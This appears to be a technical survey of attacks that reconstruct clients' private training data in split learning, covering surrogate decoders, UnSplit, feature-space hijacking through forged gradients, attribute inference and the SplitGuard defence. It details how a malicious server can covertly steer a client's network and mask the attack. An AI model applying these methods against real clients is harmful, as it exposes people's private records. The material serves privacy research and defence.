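# Surrogate models trained on public data to reconstruct private training data in split learning

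## What does the server see in split learning?

Split learning trains a single neural network across two parties who cannot or will not pool their data. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another, and split learning cuts that chain in two. The client, which might be a hospital, keeps its raw data and the first layers. The server, which usually has far more computing power, holds the remaining layers. The client runs its data through its layers and sends the server the resulting numbers. Researchers call these numbers smashed data and the layer where the chain is cut the split point.

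The client's privacy depends on smashed data being hard to turn back into the original records. Since 2020, a series of attacks has shown that a server with suitable public data can often reconstruct those records. The server collects data that resemble the client's, trains a substitute for the client's layers (a surrogate client), trains a decoder network to reverse the surrogate, and feeds the real smashed data into the decoder. How well this works depends first on what the server receives and what it has to guess.

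### Why split a network at all

Gupta and Raskar (2018) proposed split learning in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* for fields such as health care and finance, where a single organisation often has too few labelled examples, too little computing power and a duty to keep its records private. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, one party working alone with a tenth of the training images reached about 73% accuracy, while ten parties training together reached about 92%.

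The main alternative to split learning is federated learning, in which every client trains a full copy of the network and sends its weight updates to a server for averaging. This is a lot of computation for a small clinic. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) reports that with 100 clients, each client performed 0.15 trillion arithmetic operations in split learning and 29.4 trillion in federated learning. Split learning used more bandwidth with 100 clients (6 gigabytes per client, against 3 for federated learning) but less with 500 (1.2 gigabytes against 2.4).

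Researchers still pursue split learning mainly because it reduces the load on the client. *Onboard Optimization and Learning*, a 2025 survey of training on small devices, describes a federated form of split learning that cut memory use by 95.5% on smart meters with 192 kilobytes of working memory. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of split learning to adapt language models with billions of weights, most of which a small company could not load on its own machines.

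### One training step

We write f for the client's layers, g for the server's layers, X for a batch of private inputs and Y for their labels (the correct answers, such as the diagnosis for each scan). A training step runs as follows.

1. The client computes the smashed data Z = f(X) and sends Z to the server, together with Y.
2. The server computes the prediction g(Z) and the loss L = ℓ(g(Z), Y), a number that measures how wrong the prediction is.
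3. The server works backwards through g, finds how the loss would change with each of its weights, and adjusts them to lower it.
4. This backward pass ends at the split point with the gradient ∂L/∂Z, which gives the direction in which each smashed number should move. The server sends it to the client.
5. The client applies the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂Z · ∂Z/∂θ, where θ stands for the weights of f, and adjusts those weights.

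The chain rule gives the same gradients wherever the network is split, so Gupta and Raskar could show that split learning produces the same network as ordinary training on one machine. The chain rule also means that everything f learns from the training task comes through ∂L/∂Z. The client has no copy of g, so it uses that gradient without being able to check it.

### The variants

In the vanilla form described above, the server holds the labels, which can be the most sensitive part of a medical record. In the U-shaped form, the client keeps the labels and also owns the last layers, h. The server sends g(Z) back to the client, which computes h(g(Z)) and the loss. The gradient then travels to the server, through g, and back to f. Liu and colleagues note that this doubles the communication. For language models there is little choice but to use the U-shaped form, because the label at each position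 is the next piece of the text, so a server that holds the labels already holds the text.

The original scheme trains multiple clients in turn. Each client fetches the latest weights of f from the client that trained last, either directly or through an encrypted file on a server, then runs its own training steps while the others wait. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) lets all clients train in parallel. A main server runs g, and a separate "fed server" averages the clients' versions of f and sends the average back. In the first version of SplitFed, the main server also averages its per-client copies of g. In the second, it updates a single shared g on each client's smashed data in random order.

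The servers must be separate to protect privacy. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) point out in *Unleashing the Tiger* that a single server doing both jobs would have both f and g, which would remove the protection.

Clients may also hold different facts about the same people. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, give the example of a bank and an online shop that jointly build a credit-scoring model, each with its own first layers. In all these arrangements, each client sends smashed data to whoever runs g, and the attacks use that data.

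### What the server has and what it lacks

Over a vanilla training run, the server collects every batch of smashed data, the corresponding labels, and the full history of its own weights. In the U-shaped form, it does not receive the labels but still receives the gradient that comes out of h. In both forms, it never receives X or the weights of f, and it cannot query f by choosing an input and looking at the output.

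The server cannot query f, which makes reconstruction much harder. With queries, it could run its own images through f, collect as many pairs of input and smashed data as it liked, and train a decoder on them by routine methods. Training also keeps changing f, so smashed data from early and late in training come from different functions.

Gupta and Raskar thought this was enough to make reconstruction "extremely challenging". They accepted that a server could build a decoder if the client revealed its current weights, but argued that the server could not discover those weights by itself. They considered a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. Reordering its N outputs gives a network that works equally well, so there are at least N! equivalent arrangements. With 4,096 outputs and one test per second, trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe.

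The count is correct, but an attacker only needs a substitute whose outputs resemble those of f, so it does not have to find the client's exact weights or search arrangements one at a time. The server's own layers also help, because training has fitted g to the order in which the client's outputs arrive.

Descriptions of split learning differ on whether the server knows the architecture of f (how many layers, of what kind and size). In Gupta and Raskar's protocol, the server designs the network and sends the first client a description of its layers. Pasquini and colleagues instead have the clients choose the design, and the server knows nothing about f. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) assumes that both sides agree on the architecture beforehand, but also tests a server that knows only the input and output dimensions.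 An attack that needs the architecture is therefore realistic only in some deployments.

### Two kinds of server

An honest-but-curious server attacks passively, following the protocol while trying to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious server attacks actively by departing from the protocol, most usefully by sending the client a false gradient. According to Khan and Michalas (2025) in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, passive attacks are harder to detect, but active attacks give the attacker more control.

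The honest-but-curious server is the more worrying case in one respect, because the client sees no sign of an attack. The server sends exactly the messages it would send if it were not attacking, and the network still trains properly. The server can also store the smashed data and, as Zhu and colleagues observe, run the attack on them repeatedly with different settings.

### The public data

Both kinds of attack in this report need auxiliary data X′, which comes from the same domain as the private data but, in the standard setting, does not overlap with it. If the clients train on faces, X′ consists of other faces. Pasquini and colleagues require nothing more, and their attacker does not need to know what task the network is learning. Zhu and colleagues also require labels for X′. Both assumptions are weaker than those in some earlier work, where the attacker had leaked pairs of private inputs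 and their smashed data.

The usual defence of the assumption is that the parties must discuss the task and type of data before training to choose a sensible network and split point. The server therefore knows the domain and can collect public examples of it. This argument is convincing about the server's knowledge of the domain, but it doesn't show that good public examples exist. They are surely easier to find for faces than for one bank's transaction records. Experiments tend to give the server well-matched data. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, first split one benchmark equally between the client and the server, so X and X′ come from the same source.

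### Smashed data can be larger than the input

Smashed data is often no smaller than the input, despite its name. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. ResNet-20 is a standard 20-layer image classifier with nine blocks of two layers each. According to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the design, its layers produce 16 maps of 32 × 32 numbers, then 32 maps of 16 × 16, then 64 maps of 8 × 8, with three blocks at each size. The table combines those sizes with the weight counts that Zhu and colleagues give for the client's part.

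| Cut after block | Smashed data per image | Numbers per image | Weights held by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8,192 | 29,424 |
| 5 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8,192 | 48,112 |
| 6 | 16 × 16 × 32 | 8,192 | 66,800 |
| 7 | 8 × 8 × 64 | 4,096 | 124,912 |

Even when the network is split after the seventh block, so that the client holds 46% of the 274,042 weights, the smashed data contain a third more numbers than the image. The gap is wider in bytes, since a colour value takes one byte and each number in the smashed data typically takes four.

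More numbers do not guarantee that the image is recoverable. Each block ends by replacing negative values with zero, which destroys information, and training rewards f for keeping what helps classification and nothing else. But the client cannot count on a bottleneck to protect it, because at these split points there is none. (The width of the network turns out to matter for the attacks as well.)

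### The attacker's tools

An autoencoder trains two networks together, an encoder that turns an input into an internal code and a decoder that turns the code back into the input. Here the encoder is the surrogate client f̃ and the decoder is f̃⁻¹, a learned, approximate inverse of f̃. The server can train both alone on its own data X′, by reducing the difference between f̃⁻¹(f̃(X′)) and X′. Gupta and Raskar's paper already includes an autoencoder on the client's side. One variant of their method adds a reconstruction objective to the training of f to make better use of scarce labels. This objective pushes the client towards smashed data from which a decoder can rebuild the input.

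The harder job is making f̃ behave like f, because the server has no matched pairs. It holds f(X) without X, and X′ without f(X′). It can, however, compare the two collections as wholes, and a discriminator does this. A discriminator D is a network that takes one item and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the item came from the real source. Let a be a real item, here a piece of smashed data from f(X), and b an imitation from f̃(X′). The discriminator's training lowers

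L_D = −log D(a) − log(1 − D(b)),

which is small when D gives high values to real items and low values to imitations. The imitating network trains on the opposite aim, the adversarial loss −log D(b), which is small when D takes the imitation for real. The two networks improve against each other. If D ends up able only to guess, it outputs ½ for everything and the adversarial loss settles near log 2, about 0.69. Matching the collections in this way does not prove that f̃ and f treat any single image alike, so the attacks combine it with other objectives.

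A passive server can train only its own surrogate model f̃ against the discriminator. An active server can train the client's model f against the discriminator by sending the client the gradient of an adversarial loss instead of the true gradient.

### Four measures of a reconstructed image

To score an attack, researchers compare each private image x with its reconstruction x̂. The mean squared error is the average over all n numbers in the image,

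MSE = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, or about 25 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The peak signal-to-noise ratio puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. For values between 0 and 1,

PSNR = −10 log₁₀(MSE),

so an MSE of 0.01 becomes 20 decibels, and halving the error adds about 3. Low MSE and high PSNR mean a close match.

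The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images by brightness, contrast and pattern. If μ and μ̂ are the mean values in a window, σ² and σ̂² the variances, and κ the covariance between the two windows, then

SSIM = (2μμ̂ + c₁)(2κ + c₂) / ((μ² + μ̂² + c₁)(σ² + σ̂² + c₂)),

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the image is the average over windows, and identical images score 1.

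Learned perceptual image patch similarity, LPIPS, comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It runs both images through a network that already knows how to classify photographs and compares the activations inside:

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (φₗ(x)ₚ − φₗ(x̂)ₚ)‖².

Here φₗ(x)ₚ is the normalised list of activations at layer l and position p, Nₗ is the number of positions, wₗ weights each channel by its importance, and ⊙ multiplies item by item. A lower value means the images are more alike. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements of image patches and used some of them to fit the weights. On their data, distances based on deep features matched human judgements far better than PSNR or SSIM did, partly because blurring can greatly change how an image looks while changing its pixels only a little.

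## How can a stand-in model invert a network the server cannot query?

The server cannot query the client's layers f, so it trains a copy that it can query. The passive version of the attack has three steps.

1. Train a surrogate client f̃ on the auxiliary data X′, using whatever the server can observe to make f̃ behave like f.
2. Run X′ through f̃ and train a decoder f̃⁻¹ to recover each x′ from f̃(x′). The server knows both halves of every pair, so this is ordinary supervised training.
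3. Feed the real smashed data f(X) into the decoder and take its output as the reconstruction.

Zhu and colleagues run all three steps in every iteration of split training. FORA, the attack in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), instead trains its decoder after split training has finished and applies it to smashed data saved from the final round.

### Shadow models

He, Zhang and Lee (2019) worked out most of this on an easier problem in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*. In collaborative inference, a phone runs the first layers of a trained network on a new photograph, and a cloud server runs the rest. The phone's layers stay fixed, whereas in split learning f changes with every batch.

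They considered three kinds of attacker. An attacker who knows the weights of f can search for the input directly, starting from a grey image and adjusting it to lower

‖f(x) − z‖² + λ·TV(x),

where z is the smashed data under attack. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the search prefers smooth images to noise, and λ sets how much that preference counts. An attacker who can only query f trains a decoder on pairs of inputs and outputs. An attacker with neither weights nor queries still has g and some labelled images from the same source as the training data. This attacker trains a "shadow model" f̃ so that g(f̃(x′)) gives the right label, leaving g unchanged, and then runs the search on f̃ instead of f. Later attacks on split learning mostly keep the shadow model and replace the slow search with the decoder.

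The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) of their reconstructions on CIFAR-10 for a network with six convolutional layers. He and colleagues treat reconstructions below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

| What the attacker has | Cut after layer 1 | Cut after layer 4 | Cut after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of f | 0.996 | 0.694 | 0.163 |
| Queries to f | 0.999 | 0.680 | 0.220 |
| No queries, architecture known | 0.915 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
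| No queries, architecture unknown | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.079 |

Attackers without the weights reconstructed images almost as well as those with them, as long as they could query the network. Without weights or queries, the images were recognisable only when the cut was after the first layer and the attacker knew the architecture. In both rows without queries, the attacker has images from the same source as the training data, but not the training images themselves. Having the exact training images made no difference at the first layer for an attacker who knew the architecture (0.910), but it raised the score from 0.155 to 0.634 for one who did not.

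### Same task, different code

The shadow model's training asked only for correct labels, and a decoder needs more than that. For a private image x, the size of the attack's error is at most the sum of two terms:

‖f̃⁻¹(f(x)) − x‖ ≤ ‖f̃⁻¹(f(x)) − f̃⁻¹(f̃(x))‖ + ‖f̃⁻¹(f̃(x)) − x‖.

The last term is the decoder's error on the surrogate's own output. The server can estimate this error on held-out auxiliary images and train the decoder until it is small. The term before it depends on how far apart f(x) and f̃(x) are, which the server cannot measure because it never sees f's output for an image it knows. So the attack works if the surrogate encodes private images nearly as the client does, not merely if it classifies them equally well.

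Zhu and colleagues tested the basic method on ResNet-20, cut after the seventh block. The surrogate's classification loss on auxiliary images fell to about the level of the real network's loss on private images. The decoder reconstructed auxiliary images accurately, but its error on private images never stabilized and those reconstructions were poor. They attribute this to the surrogate overfitting the particular auxiliary images it was trained on.

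*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* measured the mismatch by the cosine similarity between the surrogate's codes and the client's, which is 1 when two codes point in the same direction. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate in PCAT, an earlier passive attack, reached a similarity of 0.59, and its reconstructions scored 17.3 decibels. FORA's surrogate reached 0.81 and 22.2 decibels. On photographs of faces, PCAT reached 0.48 and 12.1 decibels, and FORA reached 0.78 and 17.1. The attacks differ in other ways too, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the mismatch, but the differences are in the direction the inequality predicts.

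Codes differ partly because of the freedom that Gupta and Raskar counted: the client's outputs can come in any order, as long as the server's first layer uses the same order. The choice doesn't affect the network's accuracy, but a decoder trained with green in channel 3 and vertical edges in channel 7 fails if the client has them elsewhere. *Git Re-Basin* (2022), which traces the observation to a 1990 paper by Hecht-Nielsen, shows that such reorderings account for much of the difference between separately trained networks. Reordering the units of one ResNet made it possible to move in a straight line from its weights to those of another without the loss rising. The paper's methods align the weights of the two networks, though, and the server does not have the weights of f.

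Networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds can learn different features, not just the same features in a different channel order. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* includes heat maps from three such networks, trained to recognise smiles. The maps show which parts of the face each network relied on, and they differ visibly. Reordering the channels could not explain the difference, because each map adds up the contributions of all the channels.

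### A code with its sign reversed

The server can match the overall distribution of the surrogate's codes to that of the client's and still completely fail to fix this, and a small example shows why.

Suppose each image is a single number x, its brightness relative to mid-grey, and −x is as common as x. The client computes f(x) = 2x. The server trains a surrogate whose codes have the same distribution as the client's, and training happens to produce f̃(x) = −2x.

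Every check the server can run gives a perfect result. The two collections of codes have identical distributions, so a discriminator can do no better than chance, and the decoder, f̃⁻¹(z) = −z/2, returns every auxiliary image exactly. But a private image with brightness 0.8 reaches the server as 1.6, and the decoder outputs −0.8. The decoder therefore reconstructs every private image as its photographic negative. The mean squared error is the average of (x − (−x))² = 4x², four times the error of predicting mid-grey for every pixel.

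The problem doesn't depend on the example's symmetry. Let F(x) be the share of images darker than x. The map x → F⁻¹(1 − F(x)) swaps the darkest images with the brightest and leaves any continuous distribution of brightness unchanged. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) discusses the general case, in which a system learns to translate one kind of data into another without matched pairs. It cites proofs that, under mild conditions, every continuous distribution has maps that move individual points but preserve the distribution. In its illustration, methods that only matched distributions translated a handwritten 7 into a rotated version of a different digit.

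Longer codes leave more room for error. A round cloud of points in two dimensions looks the same after rotation by any angle, so infinitely many surrogates fit it.

### What can settle the code

Labels and the server's own layers help, because g has adapted to the client's code. Suppose g outputs "bright" whenever z is positive. With the reversed surrogate, g gets every auxiliary label wrong, and the high loss pushes the surrogate towards the correct sign. A continuous, one-to-one code for a single number must either always increase or always decrease, so here only f̃(x) = 2x fits both the distribution and the labels. But labels resolve an ambiguity only if the task depends on it. If the task were to pick out extreme images, with |x| above 0.5, g would do equally well with 2x and −2x, so the server could not use the labels to choose between them.

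Labels can also divide the matching problem into parts. A wrong surrogate then has to reproduce the distribution of codes for each class separately, which is much less likely to happen by chance. According to *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025), two classes can be enough in theory. Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single matched pair can replace the labels if each input feature affects only a few outputs. In their experiments, up to ten pairs usually gave sensible results on 128 × 128 pixel images. A server in the standard setting has no matched pairs, but these results suggest that leaking even a few records could help it a great deal. However, the results assume a fixed, invertible map, and the client's layers are neither fixed nor exactly invertible.

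Convolutions remove another large part of the ambiguity. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image, so the top left of the smashed data describes the top left of the picture, for f and f̃ alike. Consider the 4,096 numbers that ResNet-20 sends after its seventh block, arranged as 64 channels of 8 × 8. If any number could trade places with any other, the count of possible orderings would have 13,020 digits. When only whole channels can trade places, it has 90 digits. Fully connected layers mix every position together, and He and colleagues found that reconstruction quality dropped sharply at the first one. (They therefore advise keeping at least one such layer on the client.)

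A malicious server has a simpler option. It can send false gradients that push f towards an encoding the server has chosen, so it doesn't have to guess how f encodes the data.

There is also evidence that the structure of the data can sometimes be enough to work out how a network encodes its inputs, without labels or matched pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes vec2vec, which translates one model's text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning) into another's after training only on unmatched examples. When it translated from one encoder to two others, the embedding closest to its output was the correct one 99% of the time for the first and 95% for the second. For the second, a baseline that used optimal transport, another way of matching two collections, reached an average cosine similarity of 0.85, against 0.87 for vec2vec, but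 picked out the right embedding 0% of the time. A surrogate can therefore have high average similarity and still be useless for individual records.

*mini-vec2vec* (2025) describes a privacy risk in which an attacker can translate embeddings from an unknown model into the embedding space of a known one, then invert them with an existing method. But the encoders it used had finished training on general text, and they may resemble each other more than the early layers of two image classifiers do.

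### Searching without public data

All of this assumes that the server has auxiliary data. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, asked what an honest-but-curious server could do with none, knowing only the architecture of f. Their attack starts from a randomly initialised clone f̃ with weights θ̃ and a guessed input x̃. It then alternates between two searches:

- with θ̃ fixed, adjust x̃ to lower MSE(f̃(x̃), f(x)) + λ·TV(x̃);
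- with x̃ fixed, adjust θ̃ to lower MSE(f̃(x̃), f(x)).

The two searches alternate because updating both at once often gave poor results. The attack needs no decoder because x̃ is itself the reconstruction.

The clone was a good classifier when the network was split early. Averaged over the first three split points, it scored 95.6% on the MNIST handwritten digits, against 98% for the client's network, and 55.7% on CIFAR-10, against 71%. At the sixth split point on CIFAR-10, it scored 18.5%. The images were less convincing when measured by average error, which was 0.083 on CIFAR-10. A blank grey image would have the same error against a picture whose values were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Erdoğan and colleagues calculated that He's decoder attack would need between 12 and 76 queries to match their results, which shows how much even a little query access helps an attacker.

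The weakness is that the search has far more unknowns than known values. After the seventh block of ResNet-20, one image supplies 4,096 known numbers, while the attacker has to find 3,072 colour values and 124,912 weights. Adding images improves this ratio, because they share the weights, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity. For example, if the first layer computes w·x + b, replacing the image x with its negative, 1 − x, the weights with −w and the bias with b plus the sum of w leaves the output unchanged away from the image's border. The total variation is also unchanged, so nothing in the objective favours the photograph over its negative.

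The attack mostly fails on harder networks. Zhu and colleagues could not recognise its reconstructions at any of the four split points they tried on ResNet-20, and they remark that inputs can differ even when their codes match. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* reports a cosine similarity of only 0.20 between the clone and the client on CIFAR-10, and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 10.5 decibels for the reconstructed images.

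UnSplit is also slow, because every new batch requires a new search. Erdoğan and colleagues needed one to five minutes per image on a personal computer. On half of an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, Zhu and colleagues timed one training iteration under the attack at 4,213 seconds with the cut after the fourth block and 6,930 seconds with the cut after the seventh. An iteration took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds with PCAT or with their own surrogate attack, SDAR. A surrogate attack needs many iterations to train a good decoder, but SDAR could run almost 40,000 in the time UnSplit takes to attack one batch of 128 images with the cut after the seventh block.

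## What happens if the server sends false gradients?

A passive server has to imitate whatever encoding the client's layers learn, and the imitation can fail without any sign. A malicious server can instead choose an encoding it can already decode and send gradients that train the client's network to produce it. Pasquini and colleagues call this the feature-space hijacking attack. It works because the client updates its network with whatever gradient arrives and cannot check how the server computed it.

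The attacker needs only unlabelled auxiliary images from the same domain as the private ones.

### Three networks and three losses

The malicious server puts three networks of its own in place of g:

- The pilot network f̃ turns an image into a code of the same size as the client's smashed data. Its outputs define the code that the client will end up using.
- The decoder f̃⁻¹ turns the pilot's codes back into images.
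- The discriminator D takes a code and estimates the probability that it came from the pilot.

The server trains the pilot and the decoder together as an autoencoder on its own data, lowering

L_A = d(f̃⁻¹(f̃(X′)), X′),

where d is a measure of distance, in the experiments the mean squared error. It trains the discriminator to lower

L_D = log(1 − D(f̃(X′))) + log D(f(X)),

which is smallest when D gives the pilot's codes a probability near 1 and the client's codes a probability near 0. The loss that the server uses for the client's network is

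L_f = log(1 − D(f(X))),

which falls when D mistakes the client's codes for the pilot's. In a passive attack, the client's codes are the real items and the surrogate learns to imitate them. Here the pilot's codes are the real items, and the client's network learns to imitate them.

Used as written, L_f trains the client's network slowly at first. Let s be the discriminator's raw output, before the sigmoid function D = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts it to a probability. Then ∂L_f/∂s = −D. When the discriminator confidently classifies a code as the client's, D is close to 0 and the gradient nearly vanishes, even though the client's code is then furthest from the target. Pasquini and colleagues instead used the Wasserstein loss, in which the discriminator outputs an unbounded score rather than a probability. The discriminator is trained to lower D(f(X)) − D(f̃(X′)), and the client's network to lower −D(f(X)),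 so the gradient with respect to the score is always −1. They also added a penalty that keeps the discriminator's slope moderate, and report that the two changes made the attack much more stable and faster.

### One iteration of the attack

During what Pasquini and colleagues call the setup phase, each training step runs as follows.

1. The client computes f(X) and sends it to the server as usual.
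2. The server draws a batch of auxiliary images and adjusts the pilot and the decoder to lower L_A.
3. It adjusts the discriminator to lower L_D, using the client's codes f(X) and the pilot's codes f̃(X′).
4. It computes L_f, works backwards through the discriminator, and sends the client ∂L_f/∂f(X) instead of the true gradient.
5. The client applies the chain rule and adjusts f.

The false gradient has the same format as a true one, with one number for each number in the smashed data. After enough iterations, the server begins the inference phase, passing incoming smashed data through the decoder and taking the output, f̃⁻¹(f(X)), as the reconstruction.

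A small example shows why the client's code drifts towards the pilot's. Suppose each image is a single brightness x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The client's network multiplies x by a weight w, which starts at 0.5. The pilot's code is 2x, so the decoder halves its input. At first, the client's codes run from 0 to 0.5 and the pilot's from 0 to 2. Large codes come only from the pilot, so the discriminator's score rises with the size of the code, and the gradient pushes the client's codes up, which is possible only by raising w. If w overshoots to 3, codes above 2 come only from the client, and the gradient pushes w back down. At w = 2, the two sets of codes match, so the discriminator can do no better than chance and w settles. The server can then recover each private brightness exactly by halving the smashed value, without ever having seen a private image paired with its code.

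In this example, the server chooses the set of codes but not which image gets which code. If the client's network could also add a constant, it might learn 2 − 2x, the same kind of reversal that can mislead a passive attacker. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The ideal loss would be d(f(x), f̃(x)), the distance between the two codes for the same private image, but the server cannot compute it without x.

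Two design choices help make the match close enough in practice. The pilot is as simple as possible, with few layers and weights, so that its code varies smoothly and is easy to learn. The discriminator is deeper than the other networks so that it can detect small remaining differences. According to *A Stealthy Wrongdoer*, the attack captured fine detail well but visibly shifted the colours of some images, an error that can occur even when the distributions match.

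### Keeping the labels does not help

The U-shaped form does not protect the client, because none of the three losses uses the client's labels. The server sends made-up inputs to the client's last layers h, ignores the gradient that comes back, and sends the discriminator's gradient to f.

The attack also works when more than two parties each hold a piece of the network. A malicious party anywhere in the chain can ignore the gradient it receives and pass back a false one, and the honest parties between it and the first layers will propagate the false objective back to f. The attack works with any number of clients. In SplitFed, where many clients train in parallel, Pasquini and colleagues suggest that it might even work better, because the discriminator would learn from larger batches.

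### Results on images

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), Omniglot (handwritten characters in 1,623 classes, with few examples of each) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). The client held the training portion of each dataset and the server held the validation portion, so the server's images came from the same source as the private ones. The client's network was a residual network, which they cut at four depths.

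The server obtained accurate reconstructions within about 1,000 setup iterations on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, 2,000 on Omniglot and 3,000 on CelebA. Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack in *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* with its published settings and 64 images per batch. At that batch size, one pass through the training images takes 938 iterations for MNIST and about 2,540 for CelebA, so the server needs little more than one pass. Clients also rely on the server to tell them how well the network is doing, so a malicious server can report whatever validation error keeps them training.

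The depth of the cut mostly affected how quickly the attack converged. The final reconstruction error was nearly the same at all four depths, and the images were still accurate at the deepest cut. In the passive shadow-model attack of He and colleagues, by contrast, reconstructions became unrecognisable when the client kept more layers. A likely reason is that honest training lets deeper layers discard details that classification doesn't need, whereas a hijacked network learns a code from which a decoder can rebuild the image. Keeping more layers on the client, a common recommendation for privacy, therefore only delays this attack.

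Omniglot is a useful test because its many classes make it hard for the decoder to succeed by learning a few typical shapes. The attack also worked when the auxiliary faces came from a different collection and when one digit was missing from the auxiliary data.

Besides accurate reconstruction, a further harm is that the server always knows which client each recovered image belongs to, because smashed data from different clients cannot be averaged together.

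### Reading off a single attribute

An attacker may not want the whole image. It may only want to know, for instance, whether the person in it is a man or a woman. Pasquini and colleagues adapted the attack for this purpose by replacing the decoder with a classifier C, a single linear layer that predicts the attribute from the pilot's code. For an attribute a that is either 0 or 1, the pilot and the classifier train together to lower

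−[a log C(f̃(x′)) + (1 − a) log(1 − C(f̃(x′)))].

The rest of the attack stays the same. Because C is linear, the pilot has to learn a code in which a flat boundary separates the two groups, but the code does not have to preserve the rest of the image. The discriminator then pushes the client's network towards that code, and the server applies C to the smashed data.

In tests on CelebA and UTKFace, a collection of faces with a wider range of ages and ethnicities, the server inferred gender with more than 90% accuracy, in fewer iterations than full reconstruction needed. The client's task can be unrelated to the attribute. Unlike full reconstruction, this attack requires the server's auxiliary images to be labeled with the attribute, and the labels may be much harder to collect than the images. The same method can infer several attributes at once, or a numerical quantity.

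Attribute inference is also a risk for the bank and online shop from the first section, which hold different facts about the same people. *HFIA* (2025) describes an attack on this type of two-party training in which the party running the server infers sensitive features held by the client. With auxiliary data of less than 1% of the total, the attack was up to 99% accurate.

### The client's network stops learning its task

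The main objection to the hijacking attack is that it ruins the training the client agreed to. The gradient from the discriminator contains no information about the client's task, so f learns to encode images for the attacker instead of for, say, diagnosing disease. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* makes this its main criticism and argues that a client can easily notice the attack and stop training.

False gradients are hard to notice if the client only looks at accuracy, because the client does not have g and cannot run the whole network on test images. The server can also train an ordinary classifier on the hijacked smashed data and use it whenever the client asks for predictions. Pasquini and colleagues point out that in the U-shaped form, the server can train a spare network to send h outputs that lower the client's loss, while f receives gradients only from the discriminator. In federated learning,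 by contrast, every client has the full network and can measure its accuracy.

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *SplitGuard*, also tried having the client train a small classifier on its smashed data, on the theory that a hijacked network would produce worse features. This did not distinguish an honest server from a simulated dishonest one that trained the network on random labels. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 28.3% accuracy after honest training and 28.9% after random-label training. A real hijacking attack would be even less likely to show up this way, because smashed data that can be decoded into a picture of a ship must contain enough information to recognise a ship.

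What the client can examine is the gradients themselves.

### Testing the server with wrong labels

SplitGuard relies on the fact that L_f does not depend on the labels. The client occasionally sends a "fake" batch of real images with randomly chosen labels. An honest server's gradients will change a great deal, because labelling a picture of a one as an eight pushes a network that is learning to recognise digits strongly in the wrong direction. A hijacking server's gradients will not change, because the discriminator ignores the labels. The client discards the updates from fake batches so that they don't damage f.

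The client collects the fake gradients in a set F and the ordinary gradients in a set R, which it splits at random into R₁ and R₂. Let θ(A, B) be the angle between the sums of the gradients in two sets, and d(A, B) the difference between their average lengths. The client computes

S = [θ(F, R)·d(F, R) − θ(R₁, R₂)·d(R₁, R₂)] / [d(F, R) + d(R₁, R₂) + ε],

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The comparison between R₁ and R₂ shows how much gradients vary anyway. If the server is hijacking the training, F is just another random sample and S should be near 0. If it is honest, S should be clearly positive. The SplitGuard score is σ(αS)^β, where σ is the sigmoid function. With the settings in the main experiments, α = 7 and β = 1, an S of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and S has to reach about 0.31 to pass the threshold of 0.9. Hijacking servers never scored above 0.8, while honest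 servers scored close to 1.

Erdoğan and colleagues then compared several rules for turning a series of scores into a decision. "Fast" raises the alarm if the latest score is below 0.9. The averaging rules use the mean of the last 10 or 20 scores. "Voting" divides the scores into groups of five and raises the alarm if most of the group averages are too low. Every rule detected all 100 hijacking runs on every dataset within the first pass through the data. The table shows how the rules differed, giving first the share of 100 honest runs that triggered a false alarm and then the average point in the first pass at which the rule detected a real attack.

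| Rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1%, at 1.6% | 9%, at 1.6% | 20%, at 11% | 90%, at 12% |
| Average of 10 | 0%, at 14% | 3%, at 14% | 29%, at 20% | 75%, at 14% |
| Average of 20 | 0%, at 24% | 1%, at 24% | 21%, at 33% | 45%, at 26% |
| Voting | 0%, at 55% | 0%, at 55% | 2%, at 70% | 11%, at 65% |

False alarms are common when the network is bad at its task. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network was only about 36% accurate after three passes, so its loss was not much higher on wrong labels than on correct ones. The angle between fake and ordinary gradients exceeded the angle between two sets of ordinary gradients by about 60 degrees on MNIST but only about 10 degrees on the CIFAR datasets.

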